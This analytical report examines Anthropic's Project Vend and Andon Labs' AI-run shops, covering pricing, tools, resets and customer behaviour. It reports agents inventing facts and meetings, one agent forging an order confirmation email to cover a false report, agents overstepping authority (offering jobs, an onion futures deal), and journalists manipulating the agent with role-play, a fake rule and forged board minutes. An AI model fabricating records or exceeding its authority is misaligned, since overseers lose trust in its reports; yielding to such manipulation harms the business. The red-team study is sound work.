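Anthropic reports that, for a time in phase one, Claudius told customers to send their Venmo payments to an account it had made up. Lewis-Kraus writes instead that Claudius itself made payments to the invented account and ran into cash-flow problems partly as a result. Anthropic's version is easier to believe, since the tools it lists for Claudius include no way to send money.

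Neither source identifies who found the mistake or how much money was misdirected. A customer may have been unable to find the payment account, or someone at Andon Labs may have noticed goods leaving without payments arriving. Claudius could probably have caught the mistake too, by comparing its orders with its balance or by asking Andon Labs for the right account name.

If nobody had corrected the invented Venmo name, the shop would have kept handing over goods without being paid for some of them. If the name belonged to a real user, a stranger would also have received the money, and Anthropic or Andon Labs would have had to sort out the refunds.

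### Sarah and the blue blazer

The identity confusion of March 31 and April 1 began when an Andon Labs employee told Claudius that "Sarah", its invented contact there, did not exist. Anyone at such a small company would have known that. Claudius could have checked by looking for her messages or by asking.

Claudius said it had already phoned the company's main office to complain. Backlund replied that there was no main office and that Claudius had hallucinated the call. Claudius then said it had visited the headquarters at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*.

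The next morning, Claudius promised customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees reminded it that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry a parcel, and it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. According to Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, a transcript of an Anthropic video about the trial, when people told Claudius that it had not turned up, it insisted that it had been there and they had missed it.

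Everyone who wrote to Claudius corrected it accurately, but the corrections had no effect for more than a day. A language model bases its output on the preceding text, which by then included many of Claudius's own statements about being a person. A short factual message was probably not enough to outweigh them. The arguing may even have prolonged the episode, because each objection prompted a reply that added more invented detail.

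Accounts differ on how the episode ended. Anthropic wrote that Claudius eventually realized it was April Fools' Day. Petersson remembered that somebody who had become very uncomfortable asked whether it was an April 1 joke, and the transcript also shows a person pointing out the date. If Petersson and the transcript are right, that person unintentionally gave Claudius a way to end the episode. Claudius then wrote notes of a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic's security staff supposedly told it that it had been modified, as a joke, to believe it was human. It apologized to its customers and went back to work.

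Petersson estimated that the episode lasted more than 36 hours and said that staff did not reset the agent. It is fairly clear that the false explanation in the invented notes worked after several true ones had failed. Petersson guessed that the notes happened to be the right text to neutralize what came before, though he said he was no expert.

Andon Labs kept working after Claudius dismissed it, which may have been the most valuable human contribution. An ordinary contractor might have treated the dismissal as real and stopped coming.

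Backlund had seen smaller versions of the same behavior. Claudius once mentioned a friend it had met at an international snack conference. When employees suggested inviting the friend to speak at the office, Claudius said it had only chatted with the friend briefly and wouldn't feel comfortable asking.

In a more worrying case, an agent reported that an order was on its way when it had not contacted the supplier. Andon Labs' staff, who presumably knew this because they handled the purchases, challenged the agent and asked for the order confirmation. The agent forged one by writing itself an email, which it forwarded to them. Asking for confirmation would have left a manager who relied on paperwork worse off, because the forgery would have made the false report more convincing.

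### Onions at 65 cents a pound

A product engineer suggested the onion contract in phase two. To set the fixed price, Seymour Cash listed two suppliers, took 65 cents a pound as a middle estimate and calculated that 400 pounds would cost $260. The shop would gain if onions cost less than that in January and lose if they cost more.

Another employee knew of the 1958 Onion Futures Act and stepped in. Seymour cancelled the deal, apologized for the "initial overreach" and promised to stick to legal bulk sourcing.

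Not much money was at stake. One supplier Seymour had found charged between 50 and 80 cents a pound, and at either end of that range, one side would have owed the other $60. But Seymour had also written that the model could work for other bulk goods, so the shop might later have made larger bets of the same kind.

The legal danger is less certain than Anthropic's account implies. The Act now shares a section of the U.S. Code (2024), *Violations, prohibition against dealings in motion picture box office receipts*, with a ban on trading in film revenues. It forbids contracts for the future delivery of onions made "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade", which roughly means an organized exchange. Two parties agreeing on a price over an office chat program don't obviously fall under this ban, though other rules on private derivatives might have applied. A violation is a misdemeanor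 with a fine of up to $5,000, about 19 times the value of the onions, so cancelling was sensible whether or not the employee had the law right.

The agents researched the price of onions but apparently never thought to check whether the deal was legal. Claudius had a web browser, and a search for the rules on onion contracts would very likely have turned up the Act. Few human shopkeepers would have known about the Act either, so it would be harsh to blame the agents for not knowing about it, but many people would have wondered why a snack shop was taking a position on the price of onions.

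### A guard at $10 an hour

When a member of Anthropic's education team reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius asked them to become its security officer and began negotiating pay, offering $10 an hour. A second employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the offer was well below the legal minimum. Claudius backed off, adding that the plan would have needed the CEO's approval anyway.

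The minimum wage was easy to look up. California's was $16.50 an hour in 2025, according to *California's minimum wage set to increase to $16.90 per hour* (2025), from the California Department of Industrial Relations. San Francisco's was $18.67 until July of that year and $19.18 afterwards, according to *California Local and Industry-Specific Wage Increases Effective July 1, 2025* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. If the fridge was one of those in San Francisco, Claudius was offering little more than half the legal minimum.

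Claudius's lack of authority to hire a guard was harder to discover. Its first prompt had included an invitation to buy physical labor by the hour from Andon Labs, and hiring a guard is not a large step beyond that. Anthropic has not published the phase two instructions, so it is unknown whether they ruled out hiring. The second employee may simply have known what the people running the trial would accept.

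The job offer would probably have had little effect even without the correction. The would-be guard already worked at Anthropic, and Claudius could not have paid a wage without a person's help. Requiring Seymour's approval would have been a poor safeguard, because Seymour often granted Claudius's other requests. In an ordinary business, though, the same offer from an agent that controlled the payroll could have led to a wage claim.

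### The election of a chief executive

Claudius ran a staff vote to choose a name for Seymour. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organization had voted for it, then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius lost track of the vote's purpose and announced that staff had elected Mihir as the actual chief executive of the business.

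Anthropic wrote that the project's overseers "had to wrest control back" and give the chief executive job to Seymour Cash. Petersson told Latent Space that Mihir, the human chief executive, resigned the next day. Both accounts could be true if Mihir resigned because the overseers asked him to, but neither gives that explanation. Petersson could not remember how the name Seymour Cash emerged from a thread of hundreds of messages.

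Claudius could have avoided most of this without help. It had opened the vote, so the vote's purpose was in the thread, and it could have counted the people who had actually posted. But only the overseers knew that they had already arranged for an agent to do the job, and only they could enforce the choice.

It is hard to say what Mihir would have done as chief executive. He was a customer, so there was a risk that he would approve his own discounts. But Seymour was a lax boss, and Anthropic suspected that the shop made money despite Seymour, so a sensible person might have done better. The overseers were protecting the experiment at least as much as the profits, since putting a human in charge would have made it a different trial.

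Andon Labs' *Safety Report* mentions another case of this confusion, in which an agent created its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman.

### Noticing that something is odd

Some of these mistakes depended on facts that Claudius couldn't get on its own, such as the contents of the neighboring fridge or the overseers' plans for the chief executive. It also had no access to Andon Labs' staff list, though it could have checked by email. But to avoid the mistakes about the discount, the wage and the vote, Claudius needed only information that it already had or could have found in a minute, and the same is probably true of the onion law.

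People mostly helped by being suspicious. A speaker in Learning Library's transcript admits that the team had been "poorly calibrated" about how bad the agents were at spotting what was weird. The speaker adds that an agent is easier to keep in its role when people can get it to recognize that a situation is outside its normal work.

Andon Labs similarly found across its seven machines that reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking it to consider whether its plan was feasible often got it back on track, even though neither prompt contained new facts. In one deployment, an agent declared a Happy Hour at which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. After somebody asked whether this was financially viable, the agent calculated that the orders had brought in $40 and would cost about $493,345 to fill. It wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled orders made during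 the Happy Hour.

This is the clearest published example of an agent asking for help with a business decision. It asked only after a person raised the problem, which led it to do the arithmetic and conclude that the shop was heading for bankruptcy. Andon Labs does not identify the deployment, so the shop may not have been one of Anthropic's.

Corrections seem to have lasted better when they concerned a single event. Anthropic reports no second onion contract and no further attempt to hire a guard, though such occasions are rare and Claudius may not have had another chance. Discounts came up constantly, and Claudius went back to granting them after being corrected. They declined only after prompts became stricter and customers grew tired of asking. Invented facts also recurred, in different forms, after people had exposed earlier ones.

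### Corrections that nobody counted

Neither company has published a count of its interventions. Andon Labs wrote in August 2025 that it intervened regularly but did not say how often. Anthropic described a handful of incidents and said that many similar ones arose during phase two.

The published cases are probably the more entertaining ones. Andon Labs (2025), announcing its *Safety Report* on the web forum LessWrong, said it intended to share "alarming incidents" from the machines periodically. A routine correction, such as a message telling Claudius that a parcel would arrive on Thursday and not Tuesday, would be unlikely to count as one. If such corrections were common, the published cases give a poor idea of how much time people spent correcting mistakes.

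Even customers may not have seen some interventions. In August 2025, Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that Andon Labs had begun experimenting with having a more trusted model edit an agent's replies before they went out. The company also blocked some replies altogether to see what the agent would do.

Andon Labs also used models to monitor the agents. Some read the agents' messages in short overlapping stretches and flagged obvious misbehavior as it happened, but they often lacked the context to tell whether an agent was telling the truth. The company periodically had another model review longer stretches of the records. Anthropic does not credit software with catching any of the mistakes in its account. When it says who objected, the person was an employee or a member of Andon Labs' staff.

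Employees also noticed many mistakes that they did not correct. Backlund said his team was "very lenient" even about large purchases, and would refuse something like a $6,000 titanium cube only if customers had badly manipulated the agent. The number of corrections would therefore understate the number of mistakes that people noticed. Andon Labs' founders said in 2026 that they used Slack almost as a database for the agents' messages, so the companies could probably still count both.

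## How the agent was rebuilt and reset during the trial

A Slack message could stop one bad discount, but Claudius might grant another the next day. To prevent a whole class of mistakes, engineers had to change its tools, its instructions or the model itself. After phase one, Anthropic blamed many of the failures on a lack of scaffolding and suggested stronger prompts, better search tools and a customer database. It also raised the possibility of training a model specially to manage businesses, but had not trained one by the end of phase two.

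Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that Andon Labs kept the scaffold light in its Vending-Bench simulation because a generally intelligent model should not need a specialized one. A failure under a simple setup was also useful information about the model. In Anthropic's office, where real people were waiting for their orders, the engineers gradually built much of what they had left out of the simulation.

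### What the engineers added

Most of the new tools and instructions in phase two addressed a weakness that staff had already seen or could easily foresee.

| Change | Problem | How it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Claudius lost track of earlier dealings | It kept customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries on record outside the context window |
| Purchase costs always visible | Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they had cost | Claudius could compare its price with the cost |
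| Web browser | Claudius had only a basic search tool | It could read prices and delivery times on sellers' own sites |
| Payment links | A customer could order something and then refuse to pay | Claudius could collect the money first |
| Reminders | An agent can forget a job that is due later | The job came up again at a set time |
| Required research before a quote | Claudius promised low prices and fast deliveries without checking | It had to look up both before it answered |
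| Firmer prompts | Claudius gave discounts to people who pressed for them | The instructions pushed harder against its habit of agreeing |

The cost display gave Claudius information but left the decision to it. The required research went further, because a person had decided in advance what a sensible shopkeeper does when asked for a price. Anthropic found that this made prices higher and waits longer, but also more realistic. Claudius still had to find suppliers and set the price, which is a good part of the skill, but it no longer had to decide whether to do the research first.

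On the same podcast, Labenz made a related distinction between an agent that chooses how to work and a workflow whose steps a person has set. He thought anyone who only wanted a profitable vending machine should move toward the workflow. Phase two moved partway in that direction. A business owner would probably welcome this, but it makes the profits weaker evidence of what the model could do by itself.

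The engineers also split Claudius into several branches that worked in parallel, each with a context suited to its Slack thread. The branches shared a little memory so that customers still seemed to be dealing with one Claudius. Backlund told Latent Space that a single running agent gave customers a poor experience when it had to jump between ten threads, each with its own research and orders. Separating the threads may also have helped to contain confusion like that of the identity episode in phase one, when Claudius's claim to be human spread from its argument with Backlund into its conversations with customers.

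Clothius, the merchandise agent, took over a large category of requests. Its most popular custom item was an Anthropic-branded stress ball. Its pricing was not consistently good, and it sold hats with the shop's name on them very cheaply for reasons Anthropic could not explain. Anthropic still considered Clothius a more successful addition than the chief executive, partly because it let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks.

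### The AI chief executive

Andon Labs added Seymour Cash because Claudius was giving too little priority to money. Petersson told Latent Space that the team had prompted Seymour "super hard" to be capitalistic. Seymour could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report to Seymour in a Slack channel for the agents.

In one message, Seymour, the agent in charge of financial discipline, banned any price with a margin below 50%, so an item that cost the shop $2 would have to sell for at least $4. It also set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and reported revenue so far of $2,649.20. It miscalculated the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

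After Seymour arrived, there were about 80% fewer discounts and half as many giveaways, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. When Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Seymour still agreed roughly eight times out of nine.

Refunds can easily cost more than the discounts they replace. A 20% discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2, while a refund costs it $10 and the shop may not get the item back, so one unnecessary refund can cancel the savings from five avoided discounts. Anthropic does not give the number of refunds or discounts, or say whether it adjusted the changes in them for the growth in sales. Some customers presumably deserved their money back. Seymour's net effect is therefore impossible to calculate, but Anthropic's suspicion that the shop became profitable in spite of Seymour is quite plausible.

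Backlund described how Seymour's strictness wore off. Seymour would insist on the margin, Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, and Seymour would agree to an exception. Eventually they held much the same view. Petersson guessed that both agents were still helpful assistants underneath. After they had talked for hours, most of the text in their context windows was their own conversation, with little from the business.

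That may also explain the nights when the two agents, Claudius and Seymour, exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until staff woke up. Anthropic eventually stopped this with more aggressive prompting. Seymour, which was supposed to monitor Claudius, needed human monitoring itself.

The arrangement had improved by June 2026, when the agents were running on a newer Sonnet model. Backlund said Seymour now handled new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests and was better at avoiding quotes that were too low. He thought Claudius had become less dependent on a strict boss. If he is right, the chief executive was partly a workaround for a weakness in the earlier models.

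### Why the new model can't take all the credit

Petersson presents the history of the vending machines as a sign of how quickly models improve. He says the machines didn't really work at first, "kind of worked" about six months later, and then became too easy, so the company moved on to a café. The models did improve over that time, but nearly everything around them improved too.

The two phases had no clear boundary, so the model upgrades overlapped with the new tools, prompts and colleagues, and with the opening of machines in new places. The extra machines could have raised the combined profit by adding sales, but they would not by themselves have turned a loss on each sale into a profit.

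Customers also tired of pressing Claudius for deals. When fewer people ask for discounts, Claudius gives fewer, even if it agrees just as readily as before. The 80% fall therefore can't be attributed entirely to Seymour or the prompts. The share of customers' requests that Claudius granted before and after each change would be more useful, but Anthropic has not published it.

Vending-Bench provides some evidence about the model alone, because it gave each model the same scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4 started with $500 and finished with $968 on average and $444 in its worst run. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that it was more stable than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet but did not perform better overall. These results are only weak evidence about Project Vend, since phase one used Sonnet 3.7 and the simulation had no customers asking for favors. But they make it seem less likely that the first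 upgrade was enough to turn the shop around.

The *Safety Report* also suggests that Claude Sonnet 4 and a chief executive were not enough to make Anthropic's shop meaningfully profitable. By late August 2025, Andon Labs had a deployment in which two operations agents had worked under a chief executive for months. This was probably Anthropic's shop, where Claudius and Clothius worked under Seymour. The report's examples of an operations agent and a chief executive both ran on Sonnet 4, yet Andon Labs wrote that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit. Changes to prompts and tools, Sonnet 4.5 and bored customers are all possible reasons for the later improvement.

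### A comparison that would separate the causes

A basic experiment would need four versions of the shop, one for each combination of old or new model and old or new setup. The shops would have to run at the same time, in similar offices, with customers who had equal experience of pressuring an AI shopkeeper.

All four versions are necessary because the model and the tools may depend on each other. A customer database is little use to a model that never queries it, and a better model may still sell at a loss if it has no access to item costs. If the new model did well only with the new tools, the improvement could not be attributed to either one alone.

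Even this experiment would test the new setup only as a whole. To test five changes separately, such as the database, the cost display, the research rule, the prompts and the chief executive, the companies would have to run all 32 combinations for months each. Nobody is likely to install that many fridges.

Andon Labs has developed a cheaper method that could answer part of the question. It copies an agent's history from a real business and continues from that point in a simulation. Petersson described a test with an AI-run radio station, where Gemini had agreed to play a song closely associated with Nazi marches. The company replayed the request 25 times with each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. All the models had the same history and request, so this is good evidence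 that the choice of model affected that decision.

Engineers could also replay a discount request to Claudius with the old and new models, then with and without the cost display or Seymour's supervision. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that his company could swap different memory systems and customer databases to measure their effects. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has published a comparison like this for the office shops.

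Replays would be less useful for explaining several months of profit, because the customers are simulated once the copied history ends. Petersson is most confident about the realism of the first few turns. Simulated customers also may not get bored as Anthropic's employees did.

The effect of changing models at the Stockholm café is also hard to judge. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) quotes a worker who believed Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 to see how differently it would manage the business. Petersson said the café had lost 6,000 under Gemini, without naming the currency, and that GPT seemed to be doing better after about a month. But Gemini ran the café during its opening, when newspaper coverage made demand unusual. Petersson's chart also leaves out fixed costs, and the café's running total was still negative after the switch.

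### What a restart keeps and loses

Running the shop did not alter Claudius's model. Once a fact had dropped out of the context window, Claudius could use it only by looking it up in the notes or the shop's records.

In Vending-Bench, agents had a scratch pad and two other kinds of storage, but Backlund found that they mostly kept adding notes and never really went back to look things up. This is a good reason to show purchase costs automatically, so that the agent doesn't have to remember that a record of them exists. For the real shops, Andon Labs also added a memory of each customer, mainly to make the agent more enjoyable to talk to.

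Better tools did not always solve the problem. At Andon Market, Luna had scheduling tools but lost track of them and began keeping the schedule in its own text files, which became a mess. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* attributes some false statements about orders to information that no longer fit in the context window, and others to agents failing to check with a tool.

A simple restart would normally clear the context window but keep the saved notes, stock records and balance. This could end a strange conversation, but the agent might pick up the same false idea again from its notes. Claudius, for example, had recorded its invented meeting with Anthropic's security staff in its notes. To return the whole shop to an earlier state, people would also have to restore the notes and accounts, and customers would still remember what the agent had promised them.

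Backlund told Latent Space that reusing the simulation's code for phase one had made Claudius "hard to restart", which he found annoying. This implies that the team at least wanted to restart the agent, and probably did, but there is no public record of when or how often this happened, or what the agent kept afterward.

### The resets on record

Claudius recovered from its identity confusion without staff resetting it. Anthropic wrote that it did not know exactly how this happened, so the engineers had no reliable method to use if the confusion recurred.

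A few later changes count as resets. Project Vend's overseers made Seymour chief executive again after the election went wrong. The *Wall Street Journal* shop moved to a second version with Seymour in charge, and Claudius then went back to rejecting price cuts, according to To Vima. The café switched its decision-making model from Gemini to GPT-5.5, though it is unclear how much of the earlier agent's memory the new one received. Nextgov reports that Mona still has little memory.

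When the agent running on GPT-5 insisted that its imaginary Amazon script was real, Backlund warned it that Andon Labs might replace its model, monitor it intensely or shut it down. The *Safety Report* does not say that the company did any of these things.

There is no documented case of staff deleting or rewriting the notes of a live shop's agent. Andon Labs did read them, including private notes that it had told the agent nobody else could see. Experiments on the copied businesses did not change the original agent's history.

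Neither company reports restoring a shop's balance after a loss. Andon Labs could easily have done so, since it kept the balance in its own database. The most obvious occasion was the deal for $50,000 in store credit. Andon Labs doesn't say whether it canceled the credit, left it on the books or let the customer spend some of it. Outsiders can't rule out such a correction without seeing the ledger, but they have no good reason to assume one.

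### One-off tools and continual repairs

Every business pays for tools and training, so it may seem unfair to hold them against Claudius. A new shop manager expects a stock system, a list of suppliers and some instructions, and providing these doesn't mean the owner is running the shop. The customer database and the cost display are tools of this kind. Once they work, they need little further judgment from the people who built them.

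Andon Labs can also spread the work across many businesses. Petersson told Latent Space that basically the same agent runs the vending machines, the store and the café, and that the company applies what it learns from Bengt, its office agent, to the other deployments. The time an engineer spends on a tool still counts as labor, but it should not all be attributed to one machine.

Repairs are harder to excuse if they keep being needed. Andon Labs' wording suggests that somebody had to fix the software flaw behind the MacBook fraud. Seymour's all-night conversations required new prompts. When employees lost interest in discounts, they moved on to other tricks. If the engineers left, the shop would keep their old fixes but have nobody to write new ones.

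A human manager who loses money on metal cubes will usually be more careful with the next unusual product, even if nobody changes the stock system. Claudius could write itself a note, but it did not reliably use such lessons, so engineers often had to notice the pattern and put the lesson into a prompt or a tool.

The best way to tell whether the agent was a finished tool or needed continual repair would be to compare a dated list of every software change with the weekly profits. If the shop kept earning money through long periods without changes, the engineering would look like an ordinary investment. Anthropic's chart gives some dates, but not a complete list. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm may eventually provide a better test. Petersson told an audience in 2026 that it was a café "that we don't touch", though the company had replaced the model running it about a month earlier.

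## Customers who helped the agent and customers who exploited it

Claudius's customers at Anthropic gave it product ideas, paid high prices and warned it about problems. They also invented discount codes, asked for free goods and tried to buy gold for less than it was worth. Strangers would probably have spent less and cheated it less often, so the published results probably overstate both the sales and the losses from cheating that a shop serving the public would see.

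### Ideas from the lunchroom

Andon Labs' founders had expected Claudius to study which snacks sold best, order more of those and try new ones, Backlund told Latent Space. His co-founder Petersson wanted it to treat a request as a hint about demand, and perhaps stock the item if five other people asked for it too. But employees asked for all kinds of strange things, and Claudius behaved like an assistant and went looking for them.

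The tungsten cubes began as one of these requests. According to Lewis-Kraus, an engineer asked for a one-inch tungsten cube, which weighs about two-thirds of a pound. Nearly everyone then wanted one, and cubes ended up on almost every desk. Claudius would never have found tungsten by studying sales of chips and soda, so the employees deserve most of the credit for discovering the product. The shop then took its steepest loss on the cubes because of how Claudius priced them.

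The suggestion to take pre-orders was more useful. A shop that collects orders before buying unusual goods knows how many to buy and is less likely to end up with stock nobody wants. Claudius deserves some credit for acting on the idea, since human shopkeepers also take suggestions from their regulars. It is less clear that Claudius could tell a good suggestion from a bad one, because it agreed to discount codes just as readily.

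Customers' warnings helped too. In the deployment that offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1, the agent told Andon Labs that "Craig", whom it called a trusted advisor, had warned it about the shop's finances. Andon Labs credited both well-meaning customers and its own staff with such reminders.

### A well-paid and curious clientele

Having customers already in the building was a fairly normal advantage, since many vending machines stand in offices, hospitals and stations, where people have few other places to buy a snack. But ordinary drinks were hard to sell in Anthropic's lunchroom, because the company gave them away from the next fridge. This probably pushed the shop toward goods that employees couldn't get for free.

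Some customers spent more than most people would at an ordinary vending machine. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* quotes an employee who wondered on Slack why they had just paid $15 for 120 grams of Swedish Fish, a chewy candy, or about $57 a pound. Claudius may also have paid a lot for the candy, so the sale wasn't necessarily very profitable. An even more generous employee offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru.

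The shop also had little competition for some of its merchandise. Lewis-Kraus reports that Anthropic bans nearly all items carrying its brand, apparently for security reasons. Yet the shop sold Anthropic-branded stress balls. If employees could hardly get such items anywhere else, the shop had close to a monopoly on them. An ordinary shop selling printed T-shirts would have to compete with online printers.

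The novelty of buying from an AI also drew customers. Backlund said that odd special orders drove all the engagement with the first shop. Anthropic opened the New York and London machines because employees outside San Francisco felt left out, whereas an ordinary vending operator usually has to persuade a building to take a machine.

A speaker in Learning Library's transcript said that one of the most surprising things about the project was how quickly it came to seem normal. Profits still improved, which suggests that the business didn't depend entirely on curiosity. But the new offices also brought in customers for whom the shop was still new, and without weekly sales figures for each machine, outsiders can't tell how much those customers contributed.

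Office customers were probably also more honest about paying than the public would have been. Petersson told Latent Space that Andon Labs had chosen an office partly because a machine in a public place would get vandalized. An unlocked fridge with an honor system can work among colleagues, but a shop on the street would need better locks or lose more stock.

### Discount codes, free cubes and gold bars

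These same customers were far less honest on Slack. In the Learning Library transcript, an employee recalls persuading Claudius that they were Anthropic's "preeminent legal influencer". Claudius created a code that gave the employee's followers 10% off. When somebody mentioned the code while buying something expensive, Claudius rewarded the employee with a free tungsten cube. Other employees then claimed to be influencers or found other ways to get coupons, and the speaker thought the shop started losing money soon afterward.

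Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told CBS News that a member of the team got $200 out of Claudius by saying it had already promised a discount. Claudius kept poor track of past conversations, so it couldn't easily dispute the claim. Lewis-Kraus reports that employees made up discount codes and that one person received 100% off.

During phase two, employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price. This was riskier for the shop than requests for cheap chips, because gold has a public price and is easy to resell. A customer could keep buying for as long as Claudius kept selling, and the shop would almost certainly lose money on every sale. Anthropic doesn't say that any of these attempts worked.

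Even a harmless prank could affect the business. Employees persuaded Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off. In August 2025, Andon Labs described another case, in which a customer asked an agent to put a "trust" score and a "business" score in every message. The agent then seemed to prioritize raising these scores far above making a profit. It gave 10 out of 10 on both to the customer who bought the $50,000 of store credit.

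Claudius was much better at refusing dangerous requests than requests for discounts. It turned down employees who asked for methamphetamine and medieval weapons, and Anthropic reports that it also refused to explain how to make harmful substances. Claude's training prepares it for dangerous requests, but giving a discount looks like ordinary helpfulness.

Customers were not to blame for all of phase one's losses. Graham told CBS News that the shop had lost quite a bit of money and "kept getting scammed by our employees". But Lewis-Kraus describes the day in April when the shop's net worth fell 17% as an "inadvertent" fire sale of tungsten cubes. Honest customers would have bought underpriced cubes too, so this loss should still count in the shop's results.

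Anthropic welcomed customers' tricks as red teaming because they exposed flaws that could cause real trouble elsewhere. Andon Labs also valued them, writing that customers at AI and technology companies tested its agents for free, though this might "sacrifice some realism". It added that it might later move to less hostile settings.

### The Wall Street Journal's turn

As its own employees lost interest in tricking Claudius, Anthropic gave the job to journalists. It wanted to test both the phase one and phase two setups in a hostile environment it didn't control.

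The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by Joanna Stern, gives the fuller account of the trial, which began in mid-November. Stern stocked the machine and, in the first version, approved the orders.

The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model used in phase one. While only a few people were in the Slack channel, it was strict. It refused to sell cigarettes, expressed concern about selling underwear and wrote that it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions".

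Stern then opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours and sent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a 1962 Soviet vending machine in the basement of Moscow State University. Claudius eventually announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", with everything free from noon to 2 p.m. on a Monday.

The giveaway didn't end on time. Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, told Claudius that it had broken a newsroom rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and must stop charging for goods. The rule was fake, but Claudius set every price to zero. Around the same time, the shop bought the PlayStation after all, supposedly for marketing. It also bought the betta fish and the wine, and gave them all away.

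After a week, the newspaper moved to the second version, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Seymour ended the free promotion, and Claudius went back to refusing price cuts and special requests.

Long returned with forged documents. One was a PDF that presented the shop as a Delaware public-benefit corporation, which is a company with a stated social purpose. The shop's supposed mission included fun and joy for the newspaper's employees. She also posted minutes of an invented board meeting that named people in the Slack channel as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended all for-profit sales and Seymour's power to approve decisions.

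Claudius recognized the trick and told Seymour that the minutes looked fabricated and that somebody was trying to usurp Seymour's authority. Seymour told Claudius to ask four named people whether the meeting had happened, and to call the document a fake if none of them would confirm it. The plan was sensible, although one of the four was "Rob", presumably the Rob Barry who had invented the compliance rule. Stern mentions no confirmation, but after the two agents discussed the matter further, Seymour accepted the board's decision and everything became free again.

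The agents therefore noticed the fraud but failed to act on it. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals and rules because its context window had filled up. This fits the trial, in which both versions were strict at first and gave way after many more messages. Other explanations are possible, since the first version also met many more customers after a few days, and Long had a week's practice before the second version arrived.

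Graham told Stern that the model in the trial had fewer guardrails than the public versions of Claude. Anthropic also wrote that it had not added sophisticated defenses against such tricks in either phase. A company selling an AI shopkeeper would presumably add some, so a finished product may do better than the agent in the newspaper's trial.

The final loss is uncertain. Stern writes that the shop was more than $1,000 in the red after the first giveaway, but her headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars. The newspaper later returned the PlayStation 5, which costs roughly $500, so the refund could explain much of the difference. Neither Stern nor Anthropic gives a separate figure for the second giveaway.

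Stern considered the trial a complete disaster. Graham called the journalists the most eloquent red teamers he had ever seen and said that earlier models would have done far worse. Both reactions are reasonable, because a shop that fails as a business by giving everything away can still reveal problems to fix.

### What ordinary customers would change

Suppose a machine loses $50 in a month in which it gives testers free goods that cost it $200 and makes a $100 profit on novelties that only an AI company's employees would buy. Without the giveaways and the novelty sales, it would have made $50. If the novelty profit had been $300 and the overall loss still $50, the machine would have lost $150 with ordinary customers. Whether a machine would have done better or worse with ordinary customers therefore depends on the size of both amounts, which neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has published.

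The financial effect of exploitation would be hard to calculate even from the full records. Some of the people who got free cubes would have paid for them, and some testers also bought lunch snacks at full price. Removing these people from the figures would also remove their honest purchases. Long conversations with testers may also have crowded useful information out of Claudius's context window and made it worse at serving everyone else.

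Anthropic's account of phase two gives the best reason to expect better results from ordinary customers. Anthropic judged that Claudius had become much better at good-faith business, reliably finding products, charging enough to make a profit and completing sales, but that adversarial testers could still take advantage of it. This general judgment would be more persuasive with separate profit figures for the two groups, but it matches the published incidents fairly well.

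The tricks probably did the most damage in phase one and at the newspaper. By late 2025, when loss-making weeks had become rare, Anthropic's employees were trying fewer tricks, so red teaming reduced profits only slightly in those months. Those profits also included sales of branded stress balls and other goods to unusually eager customers, so they are more likely to overstate than understate what the machines would have earned in an ordinary office.

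### Cheating as a normal business risk

Others may object that losses to manipulation belong in the accounts because dealing with dishonest people is part of a shopkeeper's job. This is convincing for some of the tricks but not all. Anthropic similarly called theft a risk that any shopkeeper has to contend with, and an owner would not forgive a human manager who kept giving away stock to customers who lied.

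| What customers did | What an ordinary shop might meet | Should the loss count? |
|---|---|---|
| Said that Claudius had already promised a discount | A customer who says another clerk quoted a lower price | Yes |
| Made up discount codes | Fake or expired coupons | Yes |
| Posed as an influencer | Requests for free goods in return for publicity | Yes |
| Tried to buy gold below its market price | Resellers who look for pricing mistakes | Yes, if the shop sells such goods |
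| Forged a rule and board minutes | Fake invoices, or messages from someone posing as the boss | Partly |
| Argued for hours that Claudius was a Soviet machine | Almost nothing | No |

Long's forged minutes resembled ordinary crime more than the Soviet story did. Businesses regularly receive false instructions that seem to come from an executive or a supplier, and the copied Slack profile in the MacBook fraud worked similarly. But Long had been invited to test the machine, so she didn't face the risk of prosecution that a real forger would. Her success shows a weakness that criminals could use, but not how often they would try.

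The loss that resulted from the Soviet story was unrealistic, but the story also revealed a weakness in Claudius, which apparently could not judge when to end a conversation. A human clerk would have stopped answering long before the 140th message.

The amount of cheating is harder to judge than the type, because Andon Labs' machines surely attracted far more of it than a normal office fridge would. Anthropic's employees and the journalists were allowed to lie and found it fun, while people who cheat a human shopkeeper may have to lie to someone's face and can lose their job or get banned from the shop.

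A public shop with an AI manager might not be much safer, though. Customers would feel little embarrassment about lying to a program over text, they could try again at any hour, and a trick that worked could spread online in an afternoon. The free cube had already prompted a series of imitators inside one company. Excluding every loss from manipulation would therefore be too generous, even for a shop whose customers had no interest in AI research.

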